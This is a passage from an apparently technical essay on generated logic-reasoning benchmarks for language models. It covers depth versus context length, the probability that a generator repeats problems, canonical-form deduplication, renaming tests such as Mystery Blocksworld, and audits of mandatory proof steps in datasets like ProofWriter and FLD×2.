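P = 1 / (*k*^*m* × *n*^*l*), where *m* = (*w*^(*d*−1) − 1) / (*w* − 1) and *l* = *w*^(*d*−1).

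Here *m* is the number of nodes with an operation, and *l* is the number of nodes at the bottom. For arithmetic problems with six operations, ten values, a depth of four and a width of two, P is about 1 in 28 trillion. Logic problems have only three operations and two values, so P for the same tree is 1 in 560,000. At DyVal's easiest setting, with a depth and width of two, P for logic problems is 1 in 12. The tests had 500 problems each, so an easy logic test would repeat the same dozen problems unless the generator added links or irrelevant sentences.

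DyVal also shows how easily a tester can misread a low score as evidence of contamination. Four models scored zero on every task, including phi-1.5 and WizardMath-13B, which had done well on public benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues suggest contamination or poor training data. However, some tasks had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored far above zero on them. The models probably failed to put their answers between triple angle brackets, as the test required.

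### Having a language model write the sentences

Templates produce stilted English. One of FLD's conclusions is that "the factotum is attributable and also is sclerotic". Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, use a language model to write more natural text and keep the logic separate. Their generator, ProverGen, has three stages:

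1. A language model writes a short background story about a named character, based on a random keyword such as "elegant".
2. The generator builds the logic as bare formulas, starting from the query. It gives the query a truth value, picks a random formula that connects it to new statements, and uses a theorem prover called Prover9 to work out what values those statements need. It then repeats this for each new statement.
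3. The language model replaces the symbols with properties that fit the story and translates each formula into English.

Qi and colleagues work backward partly to keep the content coherent. A generator that started from random facts might have to make one character a poet, a visitor from Mars and a Maine Coon cat. The language model also drafts each rule in a general and a specific form, and the generator uses the general form only if the model judges that it fits common sense. "Everyone is either a musician or a poet" does not fit, so the text says this only of the character.

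Some of ProverGen's distractors concern a different character. Others look relevant but don't help the proof. For example, a rule might derive a needed statement from two others, one of which has an unknown truth value. The resulting benchmark, ProverQA, has 1,500 problems, divided equally into groups with 1–2, 3–5 and 6–9 steps. Leading models at the time barely exceeded 50 percent on the group with the most steps.

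The translation is the weak point because Prover9 works only on the formulas. If the language model mistranslates one, the label may no longer fit the text. Zhu and colleagues considered using GPT-4 to write DyVal's descriptions but left it for future work because the results would be hard to verify. The familiarity effect from the Greek study is another concern. Fine-tuned models in that study did better on text by a language model related to the one that had written their training data. Llama 3.1 70B wrote ProverQA's text, so a tester should be cautious about using it to compare Llama models with others.

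Rules that fit common sense also have a drawback, because a model may be able to use general knowledge to guess what follows. The nonsense in PrOntoQA and FLD prevents this. I therefore expect natural wording to suit tests of reasoning in everyday language and invented words to suit tests of deduction alone.

### What ProloNg found

ProloNg has 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22. Each program has one provable and one unprovable query, so there are 2,400 problems and guessing scores 50 percent. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested three closed models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7) and five with downloadable weights (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B). All came out between February and April 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so the depths at which these eight failed don't show the limit of current models.

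All eight models were nearly perfect on shallow problems, and most were close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and had fallen to 67 percent accuracy at depth 20.

As the problems got deeper, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly erred by answering "unprovable", and by depths 16 to 18 they gave that answer most of the time. GPT-5.5 did the same to a lesser extent. The Qwen3.5 models often hit the limit of 82,000 output tokens before answering, even at depth 10. A model that always answers "unprovable" gets every unprovable query right, so testers should report accuracy separately for provable and unprovable queries.

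Al-Negheimish and colleagues also checked whether correct "unprovable" answers had the right reason. Each unprovable query fails because of one altered fact, so a sound explanation should identify it. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times but identified the missing fact in only 34 cases. In 21 others it cited something provable as the reason, in 15 its explanation was vague or incomplete, and in 14 it gave no reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 91 unprovable queries right but identified the missing fact in only 11 percent of them. It also wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries.

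The figures for GPT-5.5 are less certain because OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's reasoning, which may leave out the relevant step. GPT-5.5 also did the classification, and the researchers checked a tenth of it by hand. But DeepSeek's full reasoning is available, and its result is worse. On problems this deep, a correct "unprovable" is poor evidence of deduction. Anyone looking for a proof inside the model would do better to start with the provable queries it gets right.

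### Depth or length?

It is tempting to conclude that these models can't reason more than about ten steps deep. But deeper problems in ProloNg are also much bigger. The median program has 3 rules at depth 2, 95 at depth 10 and about 2,400 at depth 22, and the prompt grows from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,071 at depth 22. Every rule is part of the proof, so a "depth 10" proof typically requires 95 rule applications, not ten. (Al-Negheimish and colleagues say that every fact is necessary too, but about half of the facts belong to the other query.)

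To separate the effects of length and depth, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a correct answer change with each factor:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × length + *b*₂ × depth

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, and *a* is a baseline that varies by model. Length is the logarithm of the context length, and both length and depth are in standard deviations. In the original data, length and depth had a correlation of 0.97, so the regression had little information to separate their effects, even though length seemed to explain almost everything. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of *r* between two factors multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1/(1 − *r*²), which is about 17 here.

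Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore made a new set in which problems of different depths share the same text. They generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about intermediate conclusions as well as the final one. If proving *p* requires *q*, for example, then *q* is a shallower query against the same program. Each program had one provable and one unprovable query at each of six depths, for a total of 600 problems. The correlation between length and depth dropped to 0.0003. They tested only the four open models in the table below.

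| Data | Models | Length (*b*₁) | Depth (*b*₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | all eight | −1.38 (p < 0.001) | −0.18 (p = 0.012) |
| Original | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models | −1.48 (p < 0.001) | −0.15 (p = 0.108) |
| Shared context | the same four | −0.54 (p < 0.001) | −0.36 (p < 0.001) |

In the shared-context data, one standard deviation more length cuts the odds of a correct answer by about 42 percent, and one standard deviation more depth cuts them by about 30 percent. The average accuracy of the four models is easier to interpret:

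| Depth | Original, % correct | Original, median tokens | Shared context, % correct | Shared context, median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 133 | 85.5 | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 196.5 | 83.3 | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 350.5 | 77.3 | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5 | 690 | 76.5 | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3 | 1,328.5 | 74.7 | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 2,543 | 68.3 | 2,604 |

At depth 0, the model only has to check whether the query is among the facts, yet its score drops by nearly 14 points with the longer text. With the length held constant, the score drops by another 17 points from depth 0 to depth 10. Each shared-context figure is based on 400 answers, so the small differences between neighbouring depths could be due to chance, but the overall decline is too large for that.

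Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that length and depth matter to a comparable extent. I think the experiment shows that both matter, but not how they compare. The original programs range from a few lines to thousands, while the new ones are all of depth 10, so a standard deviation of length means something different in each dataset. The coefficients for length (−1.48 and −0.54) therefore can't be compared directly, and a different range of programs would change the balance between length and depth.

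The redesign also leaves other effects mixed together. A shallow query against a large program leaves most of the rules unused, so the effect of length includes the effect of having to ignore these distractors. A deeper query still needs many more rule applications, so the effect of depth includes the effect of more work. If the Qwen3.5 models run out of tokens, the failure counts as an error whatever its cause.

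### What else changes with depth

Depth can also overstate how hard it is to find a proof. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, consider a chain of a thousand rules in which each conclusion leads to exactly one other. The proof is very deep, but there is only one possible next step at every point. They therefore measure lookahead, the number of levels a systematic search has to explore to identify the right next step. A chain of any length has a lookahead of one.

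The DeepRD generator controls lookahead and the number of branches at the starting point. It creates a graph and then writes each connection as a sentence with invented words, such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack". DeepRD was designed after a public graph benchmark turned out to be easier than it looked. That benchmark's hard problems had at least 26 nodes, but their average lookahead was at most about 1.8, and OpenAI's o3-mini solved 99 percent of them. As lookahead increased in DeepRD's problems, the reasoning models of 2025 eventually failed abruptly. They also failed on long chains, which require no search, so lookahead can't replace depth as a measure, and a generator should record both.

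The effect of depth also depends on the kinds of inference. In the ScaleLogic experiments, the number of training steps needed to reach 90 percent accuracy grew in proportion to *D*^γ, where *D* is the depth. With simple if-then rules, γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training. With "and", "or", "not" and "everyone" included, γ was 2.60, so doubling the depth required about six times as much training. Part of this difference may again come from the proof's size, because rules with several conditions add branches.

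To isolate depth, a tester can hold the number of rule applications constant and vary the shape of the proof. A chain of seven one-condition rules has depth seven and width one, while a full tree of seven two-condition rules has depth three. The chain needs one stated fact and the tree needs eight, so adding seven distractor facts to the chain makes the texts similar in length. The problems then differ in their number of distractors, so the tester would have to vary that number separately for each shape.

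## How new a regenerated problem is: words, structure and repetition

A generated problem can be worded in a new way and still have the same proof as one the model trained on. How well a regenerated test rules out memorization depends on what the tester changed and how often the generator repeats itself.

### Four levels of novelty

A tester can replace the problem about Anne from the first section with something new at four levels. Each level removes a different advantage that the model may have gained from earlier training.

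| What is new | Example | What it rules out | What may still help the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words | Fiona replaces Anne, and other adjectives replace the old ones | Recalling the text word for word | A stored solution that survives renaming |
| The structure, from the same sampler | The old program draws new facts and rules | Recalling the whole problem, if repeats are rare | Familiar wording and the sampler's habits |
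| The sampler, over the same logic | A program that works backward from the query replaces one that draws random facts and rules | Relying on habits that only the old sampler had | Habits that both samplers share |
| The rules or the depth | Proof by cases, or ten steps where the old data stopped at five | Relying on a method that works only for the old kinds of proof | Practice on similar proofs elsewhere |

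A tester can combine new words with any of the other changes. But if the words and the sampler both change and the score drops, either change could be the cause.

Changing the sampler can have a surprisingly large effect. Juran and colleagues point to a 2023 experiment in which BERT, an early language model, learned to solve problems from one sampler but failed on problems from another that used the same logic. New rules and greater depth are the most demanding changes. Their results are also the hardest to interpret, because a model that never memorized anything may still fail the harder problems.

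### How often a generator repeats itself

A new structure from the same sampler only rules out stored problems if the sampler rarely produces the same problem twice. Suppose it can produce *N* different problems, all equally likely, and the model has trained on *m* independent draws. Each draw misses a given test problem with probability 1 − 1/*N*, so the chance that the model has seen it is

P(seen) = 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*m* ≈ 1 − e^(−*m*/*N*)

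The result depends almost entirely on the ratio of *m* to *N*. The numbers of possible DyVal trees in the table below come from the previous section. The last row is for Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from what they say.

| Problems | Possible (*N*) | Seen in training (*m*) | Chance that a test problem was seen |
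|---|---|---|---|
| DyVal logic, easiest setting | 12 | 50 | 98.7% |
| DyVal logic, four levels | 560,000 | 100,000 | 16% |
| DyVal logic, four levels | 560,000 | 1,000,000 | 83% |
| Knights and Knaves, eight people | 10²⁴ | 10¹² | 1 in a trillion |

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the figure of about 10²⁴ in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* and estimate that 30 percent of these puzzles have a unique solution. Their count may treat puzzles as different when only the order of the people differs, but eight people can be ordered in only 40,320 ways, so more than 10¹⁹ puzzles would remain without those duplicates. With two people, the same program can produce so few distinct puzzles that Xie and colleagues made only 200 for training, compared with 1,000 for each larger group size.

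Real samplers don't make all problems equally likely. If problem *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the formula becomes

P(seen) = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*m*

If a generator has 1,000 possible problems but draws half of its output from ten of them, then after 100 training problems, the next one has a 52 percent chance of being a repeat. The chance would be 10 percent if all 1,000 were equally likely.

Uneven sampling usually makes repeats more likely, but not always. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, prove that equal probabilities minimize the chance of a repeat only while *m* is below about *N* + √(2*N*), which is 1,045 in this example. After 10,000 training problems, the chance is slightly lower with the uneven probabilities (99.7 percent) than with equal ones (99.995 percent), because the model may still have missed some of the rare problems.

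A tester who doesn't know the probabilities can estimate the share of new problems from a sample. The Good–Turing estimate, which Berend and Kontorovich trace to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, is the number of items that occur exactly once divided by the sample size. If 2,000 of 10,000 generated problems occur exactly once, the next problem has about a 20 percent chance of being new. This estimate applies to a model trained on about 10,000 problems from the generator, and fewer problems would be new to a model trained on a million.

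### BeyondBench's collision bound

Some researchers use this kind of arithmetic to argue that contamination is impossible in practice. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) generate problems for 44 tasks, including sorting, Sudoku and logic grids. They say that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances and assume that a training corpus contains fewer than 10¹² items. The chance that a given test problem is in the corpus is then below 10¹²/10¹⁵, or one in a thousand.

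That is the chance for a single problem. For a test of *t* different problems, the chance that the model has seen at least one is 1 − (1 − *t*/*N*)^*m*. With *N* at 10¹⁵, *m* at 10¹² and a test of 1,000 problems, this is 63 percent. But the expected number of leaked problems is only one, which would barely change the score, so the bound is good enough for its purpose if its assumptions hold.

The calculation assumes that the corpus consists of independent, equally likely draws from the possible problems. This greatly overestimates overlap in one respect, since most of a training corpus is not Sudoku, but underestimates it in others. Srivastava and colleagues themselves note that popular sources and duplicated text make overlap more likely, and that paraphrases also count as overlap if the tester cares about them.

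A bigger concern is that 10¹⁵ is the number of pairs of parameter settings and random seeds, and two seeds can produce the same problem. One task asks the model to place *n* queens on an *n* × *n* board so that none attacks another, with *n* from 4 to 12 and optional starting constraints. Without those constraints, there are only nine different problems, however many seeds are used. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for both this task and Boolean satisfiability, more than 10¹² in one place and more than 10³⁰ in another. If the true number were 10¹², a corpus of 10¹² draws would have a 63 percent chance of containing a given test problem.

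The bound also doesn't cover deliberate or accidental copying of the test. BeyondBench's standard evaluation set uses random seed 42, and its code is public, so anyone can reproduce those problems and post them online. A generator produces the same problems each time it runs with the same seed, so to get the benefit of regeneration, a tester has to use a new seed for each evaluation and keep it private until the models have answered.

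There is some direct evidence that BeyondBench's answers were not yet easy to find online. Web search raised GPT-5's score on MATH500, a public set of competition problems, from 78.2 to 94.6 percent, but raised its score on BeyondBench's hard tasks only from 50.3 to 51.8 percent. This comparison only tests whether the answers are online. A model could have learned the generator's patterns without seeing any of the test problems. Srivastava and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantee covers exact instances, and they regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning.

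### New text with an old structure

Counting texts can greatly overstate how many different problems there are. The problem about Anne uses two names and five adjectives. RuleTaker has eight names and fourteen adjectives for people, so there are 8 × 7 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10, or about 13.5 million, ways to fill them in. The six facts and rules can also appear in 720 different orders. That makes about 9.7 billion texts, all with the same two-step proof and the same distractors.

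Juran and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in the proofs of ProofWriter itself. They identified each question's mandatory steps, the rule applications that occur in every possible proof, and sorted them by kind. The depth-5 questions use only 42 combinations of kinds, counting how often each kind occurs but ignoring order. If all 42 were equally likely, a model trained on 100 such questions would have a 91 percent chance of having already seen the combination in a new question.

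ProofWriter has more than 42 different depth-5 problems, because the same types of step can form different trees and the distractors vary. But running the program again with a new seed would probably produce mostly the same combinations of step types, and a model that had learned to handle each combination separately could do well without a general method.

### Detecting repeats with canonical forms

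A tester can find repeated structures by converting every problem to a standard version, called its canonical form, and looking for matches. Two problems have the same canonical form exactly when they are the same apart from names and sentence order.

Numbering the names and adjectives in order of appearance can show that two problems have the same structure, but it depends on the order of the sentences. "Anne is cold. Anne is kind. Bob is rough" becomes "P1 is A1. P1 is A2. P2 is A3", and so does the version with Fiona and new adjectives. Shuffling the sentences of one version can change its numbering, and then the two no longer match.

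One solution is to try every order and keep whichever numbered version comes first alphabetically. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024), a paper on programs that solve logical formulas, defines a normal form in essentially this way. It also proves that computing such a form is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. No known method is guaranteed to be fast on large networks. The problem about Anne has 720 orders, but a RuleTaker theory with 24 sentences has about 6 × 10²³.

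In practice, colour refinement is a good shortcut. It gives each item a label based on where it occurs, then repeatedly updates the label using those of its neighbours. In the problem about Anne, "cold" and "rough" start with the same label, because each occurs in one fact and as the only condition of one rule. Their labels become different once they include the rules' conclusions, since the rule for "cold" leads to "quiet" and the rule for "rough" leads to "not quiet". Problems that differ only by renaming always end up with the same set of labels. Different problems occasionally do too, so a final exact comparison is necessary.

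*Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* (2026) applies this to a library of more than 200,000 mathematical theorems. The program sorts theorems into buckets by their labels and runs the exact comparison only within each bucket. *Detecting and Explaining (In-)equivalence of Context-Free Grammars* (2024) applies such a check to 55,662 attempts at writing a grammar, a set of rules that defines a formal language. Merging attempts that differed only in variable names or rule order left 30,302.

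With the same method, a tester could report what share of problems in a regenerated logic benchmark have a structure that also occurs in ProofWriter, and what share repeat another problem in the new set. Computing both shares for the proof alone, as well as for the whole problem, would catch old problems that look new only because of an added irrelevant fact. Canonical forms miss some repeats that involve more than renaming, such as a version that replaces "not quiet" with "loud" throughout.

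### Invented, true and false vocabularies

The choice of new words affects how hard a problem is, even when its structure stays the same. PrOntoQA, the generator from the earlier renaming test, can use real categories as well as invented ones, and it can make true statements about the real ones or false statements such as "Each sheep is a feline". A model may be able to guess the answer from general knowledge when the statements are true, but that knowledge is misleading when they are false.

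*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), the paper that introduced PrOntoQA, gives an example with invented words. Alex is a zumpus, and the question is whether Alex is hot. Zumpuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are wumpuses, wumpuses are impuses, impuses are dumpuses, and dumpuses are not hot, so the answer is "false". InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, followed this chain correctly as far as "dumpus". It then used the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses instead of the rule that dumpuses are not hot. Later it used a rule that wasn't in the text, concluded that Alex was feisty, and answered "true". Since nobody knows any facts about dumpuses, the error is clearly in the reasoning.

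Real words with new meanings can hurt a model's performance more than meaningless ones. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested whether models could work out the state of a game several moves ahead from its formal rules. It replaced the names in 35 games with placeholder terms, dictionary words or random strings. The models did slightly worse on average with all three, but dictionary words hurt most and random strings least. A likely reason is that the model has to ignore a dictionary word's usual meaning to follow the rules.

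### Mystery Blocksworld

The best-known renaming test comes from planning rather than deduction. In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks with four actions, such as picking up a block and stacking it on another. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but gives everything an unrelated name, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and "on top of" becomes "craves". *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced this renaming and a second one that uses random letters and digits.

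Juran and colleagues confirmed that Mystery Blocksworld, a renamed version of Blocksworld, has the same structure as the original, with the same plan lengths, number of plans and unavoidable actions. Before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, appeared in 2024, models solved up to 62.6 percent of ordinary Blocksworld problems but under 5 percent of the renamed ones, a difference due to the words alone.

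Later models depend on the words much less. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), an early version of o1 solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 percent with misleading words and 37.3 percent with random strings. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer models on 360 freshly generated tasks from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, and then replaced all names with random strings:

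| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks. Its small drop in accuracy therefore understates how much the ordinary names helped.

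### What a drop after renaming shows

The results of Corrêa and colleagues are good evidence that a large drop doesn't prove a model memorized the original test. Their tasks were new, and some had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of over 1,000 steps, so the models can't have memorized the solutions. All five models in the table still did worse after the renaming.

There are simpler explanations. A model can infer from "pick up" that the hand is now full, but it has to keep looking up what "attack" does. Familiar names may also remind the model of a general strategy, such as first putting all the blocks on the table. It learned that strategy in training, but the strategy is knowledge of the domain rather than of the test problems.

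Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the names replaced by meaningless tokens. The model solved 67.5, 62.5, 47.5, 37.5 and 40 percent of them. With only 40 problems, the margins of error are wide and the small differences between steps mean little, but the overall fall from 27 solved problems to 16 fits the idea that each familiar name helps a bit.

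Debnath and colleagues generated these problems themselves, but their generator uses as few as two blocks. Small Blocksworld problems are not very new because so few arrangements are possible, only 13 for three blocks. Some of the 40 problems may therefore match public ones by chance, so the larger tasks of Corrêa and colleagues are better evidence.

The choice of replacement words can matter as much as the decision to rename. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B the same 300 four-block puzzles under 15 different sets of names. Its accuracy was 96 percent with the ordinary names and ranged from 5 to 47 percent with the new ones. It did worst when the new words formed a coherent scenario of their own, such as planting and harvesting. A tester who tried only one set could conclude that the model keeps as little as a twentieth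 of its original accuracy or as much as half.

A small drop also doesn't prove that memory played no part. When Kharlapenko and colleagues used random strings, QwQ-32B recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back into the usual actions. It needed about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. They take this as a sign that its training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld, which was itself meant as a remedy for contamination.

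Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure after all the names had changed. But this doesn't seem to have protected its score, which fell by seven tasks in total across the four domains it recognized and by seven across the other four.

### Separating memory from wording

Altering a problem so that its correct answer changes gives better evidence of memorization. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports such a test with computer code. Models asked to predict the output of altered programs sometimes gave the original program's output instead. Difficulty alone would not explain that particular wrong answer. When the test also hid the names of variables and functions, these errors became much rarer and often vanished, so the names apparently triggered the memory. For a deduction problem, a tester could change one fact so that the label flips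 and see whether the model still gives the old label. With only two or three labels, a model could give the old one by mistake, so this would be evidence of memorization only if it happened more often than errors on comparable new problems.

A tester can also add new problems in the old vocabulary, as suggested earlier for ProofWriter. Crossing old and new problems with old and new words gives four accuracies:

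| | Old words | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Old problems | *A* | *C* |
| New problems from the same sampler | *B* | *D* |

*B* − *D* is the effect of the words alone, because the model can't have stored the new problems. *C* − *D* is the advantage on old problems that remains after renaming, and (*A* − *B*) − (*C* − *D*) is the additional advantage that depends on the original words. A simple renaming test measures only *A* − *C*, so it can't separate these effects. The comparison works only if the old and new problems are equally hard and a check of canonical forms confirms that the new ones don't repeat the old.

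Even *B* − *D* does not always measure familiarity, because one wording can be clearer than another. The FLD×2 generator often expresses a general rule with "some" or "something", as in "Some man is unplanned if the one is a kind of a shadowed". Juran and colleagues noticed that models read such sentences as statements about one particular thing. They took 161 problems whose proofs used such a rule, changed only the quantifier (for example, "something that" became "everything that"), and ran two models three times on each version.

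Accuracy rose from 59 to 66 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 58 to 63 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both gains are borderline, with intervals of 0 to 13 points and −1 to 11 points. Replies to the unchanged prompts varied by about as much between an earlier run and this one, so the comparison uses only replies from the same day. The effect may be small, but it has nothing to do with whether the models had seen the problems before. A tester who writes new templates should try several wordings of the same problems before attributing a low score to weak reasoning or a high one to memory.

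## Checking that the stated depth is really needed

The problem about Tessa from the section on generators passed two checks. A solver confirmed that "Tessa is proud" follows in two rounds, and that it no longer follows when "Tessa is late" becomes "Omar is late". Suppose we add two more distractors, the fact "Tessa is old" and the rule "If someone is old then they are rich". Tessa is then rich, so the existing distractor "If someone is late and rich then they are proud" gives a second proof that she is proud. This proof also takes two steps and depends on Tessa being late, so the problem still passes both checks. But a model can now answer correctly without taking either of the steps we planned.

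A planted proof shows the depth of only one route to the answer. Juran and colleagues instead measure what all the proofs of a query have in common. They audited eight datasets this way, then wrote a generator that guarantees its problems need the stated depth.

### What every proof shares

Juran and colleagues treat a proof as a set of steps, each of which applies a particular rule to particular premises to reach a particular conclusion. A step is mandatory if it occurs in every proof of the query. A tester can find the mandatory steps without listing every proof, because any one proof contains all of them. The tester takes one proof, forbids each of its steps in turn, and reruns the solver each time. If the query still follows, the forbidden step is not mandatory.

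In the original Tessa problem, the steps from "wet and late" to "loud" and from "loud and tall" to "proud" are both mandatory, because forbidding either one makes the query unprovable. After the two additions, the query is still provable when either one alone is forbidden, so neither step is mandatory.

The number of mandatory steps can make a problem look easier than it is. A query with two entirely separate ten-step proofs has no mandatory step, but proving it still takes at least ten steps. Juran and colleagues therefore also record the fewest levels in any proof (the depth, as defined earlier) and the fewest steps in any proof. They also count the minimal proofs, which are those that fail if any one step is removed.

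The same idea applies to premises. A minimal premise set is a set of stated facts and rules that proves the query but would fail to if it lost any member. The extended Tessa problem has two such sets. One contains "tall", "wet", "late" and the two planned rules, and the other contains "late", "old" and the two rules about being rich. Juran and colleagues call a problem over-determined if it has several minimal premise sets and no mandatory step. They call it re-routed if it has only one minimal premise set, but a reasoner can combine the premises in different ways that have no step in common. (Both terms apply only when the shortest proof has at least two steps.)

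Over-determination depends only on which statements follow from which others. Re-routing also depends on which inference rules the reasoner may use, and this can matter a lot even in a simple chain.

### A chain with 42 proofs

Suppose a problem states *a*, *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, where the arrow means "if … then", and the query is *c*. The obvious proof uses modus ponens twice. This is the rule that applies an implication to a fact:

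1. From *a* and *a* → *b*, conclude *b*.
2. From *b* and *b* → *c*, conclude *c*.

If the reasoner may also use hypothetical syllogism, the rule that chains two implications into one, there is another proof:

1. From *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, conclude *a* → *c*.
2. From *a* and *a* → *c*, conclude *c*.

Both proofs end by deriving *c* with modus ponens, but they apply it to different formulas, so their final steps are different. The proofs share no step, and neither planted step is mandatory. Yet both proofs use all three premises, so the problem is re-routed.

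The number of proofs grows quickly with the length of the chain. Juran and colleagues use a chain with five planted steps, made up of the fact *a* and the implications *a* → *b*, *b* → *c*, *c* → *d*, *d* → *e* and *e* → *f*, with *f* as the query. A reasoner can combine any two neighbours in this list, either a fact with the implication after it or two implications, and replace them with the result, so each proof is a way of bracketing the six items in pairs.

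To count the bracketings, let *B*(*n*) be the number of ways to bracket *n* items. The last step of any proof joins a group on the left with a group on the right, so we add up the possibilities for each place where the list can split. This gives *B*(1) = 1, *B*(2) = 1, *B*(3) = 2, *B*(4) = 5 and *B*(5) = 14, and then:

*B*(6) = *B*(1)*B*(5) + *B*(2)*B*(4) + *B*(3)*B*(3) + *B*(4)*B*(2) + *B*(5)*B*(1) = 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42

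All 42 proofs have five steps and use all six premises, but no step occurs in all of them. The first planted step, from *a* to *b*, occurs in 14 proofs, and the third, from *c* to *d*, occurs in only four.

Some of the proofs are also shallower than the planted one. A reasoner can derive *c* from the first three premises and *c* → *f* from the last three, then join the two results. Each derivation takes two levels and the join adds one, so the proof has three levels instead of five. In general, a chain of *n* steps needs only log₂(*n* + 1) levels, rounded up.

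| Five-step chain | Modus ponens only | With hypothetical syllogism |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps | 5 | 5 |
| Fewest levels | 5 | 3 |
| Minimal proofs | 1 | 42 |
| Mandatory steps | 5 | 0 |
| Minimal premise sets | 1 | 1 |

### What happens when the rules change

The chain illustrates a general result that Juran and colleagues call monotonicity. Adding inference rules can make steps avoidable but never mandatory. Every proof under the smaller set of rules is still a proof under the larger set, so a step that occurs in every proof under the larger set must also occur in every proof under the smaller one. For the same reason, extra rules can't increase the minimum number of steps or levels. The result holds for sound rules, meaning rules that never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

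An audit's finding that a step is avoidable is therefore more secure than a finding that it is mandatory, because a reasoner with additional rules can still avoid every step the audit found avoidable, and possibly others. When Juran and colleagues added rules that merge two steps into one, the average number of mandatory steps fell from 11.1 to 8.7. The ranking of problems stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83, so comparisons between problems are more reliable than the counts.

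### The audit of existing datasets

Juran and colleagues translated each dataset's logical forms into one of their own formal systems and first checked that the labels came out the same. They did for all 11,376 true-or-false questions from ProofWriter and all 455 problems they drew from FLD×2. The main results are averages per problem:

| Sample | Stated depth | Fewest levels | Fewest steps | Mandatory steps | Problems with no mandatory step |
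|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 (300 problems) | 5 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 (400 problems) | 5 | 2.38 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| ZebraLogic (400 grid cells) | none | 2.79 | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |

ProofWriter does well. Its stated depth matches the fewest levels, as expected, because the dataset defines depth by the shallowest proof. The new finding is that nearly all of the steps in that proof are mandatory. The averages also show that ProofWriter's deep proofs hardly branch. A proof with five levels needs more than five steps if any rule combines two derived conclusions, and the average is only 5.05 steps. The next section covers a separate weakness, a link between ProofWriter's labels and negated queries.

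However, the ProofWriter result depends heavily on which inference steps the audit allows. For ProofWriter, a reasoner can apply a stated rule to facts but can't chain two stated rules together. For FLD×2, it can. This difference is reasonable, because FLD×2's own proofs chain implications and ProofWriter's don't, but it means that 4.74 and 2.08 are not directly comparable. Allowing chaining in ProofWriter could only lower its figure. For a problem that is a plain chain of rules with one condition each, the figure would fall to zero. Nobody seems to have measured how far the average would fall.

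The stated depth of FLD×2 also needs adjusting, because the dataset counts applying a general statement to a particular individual as a step and the audit doesn't. Without those steps, the proofs at depth five average 4.35 steps. The following table uses this figure.

| FLD×2, stated depth | Steps in the planted proof, adjusted | Fewest steps | Mandatory steps | Minimal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
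| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.93 | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| 4 | 3.29 | 3.17 | 1.71 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 3.56 |

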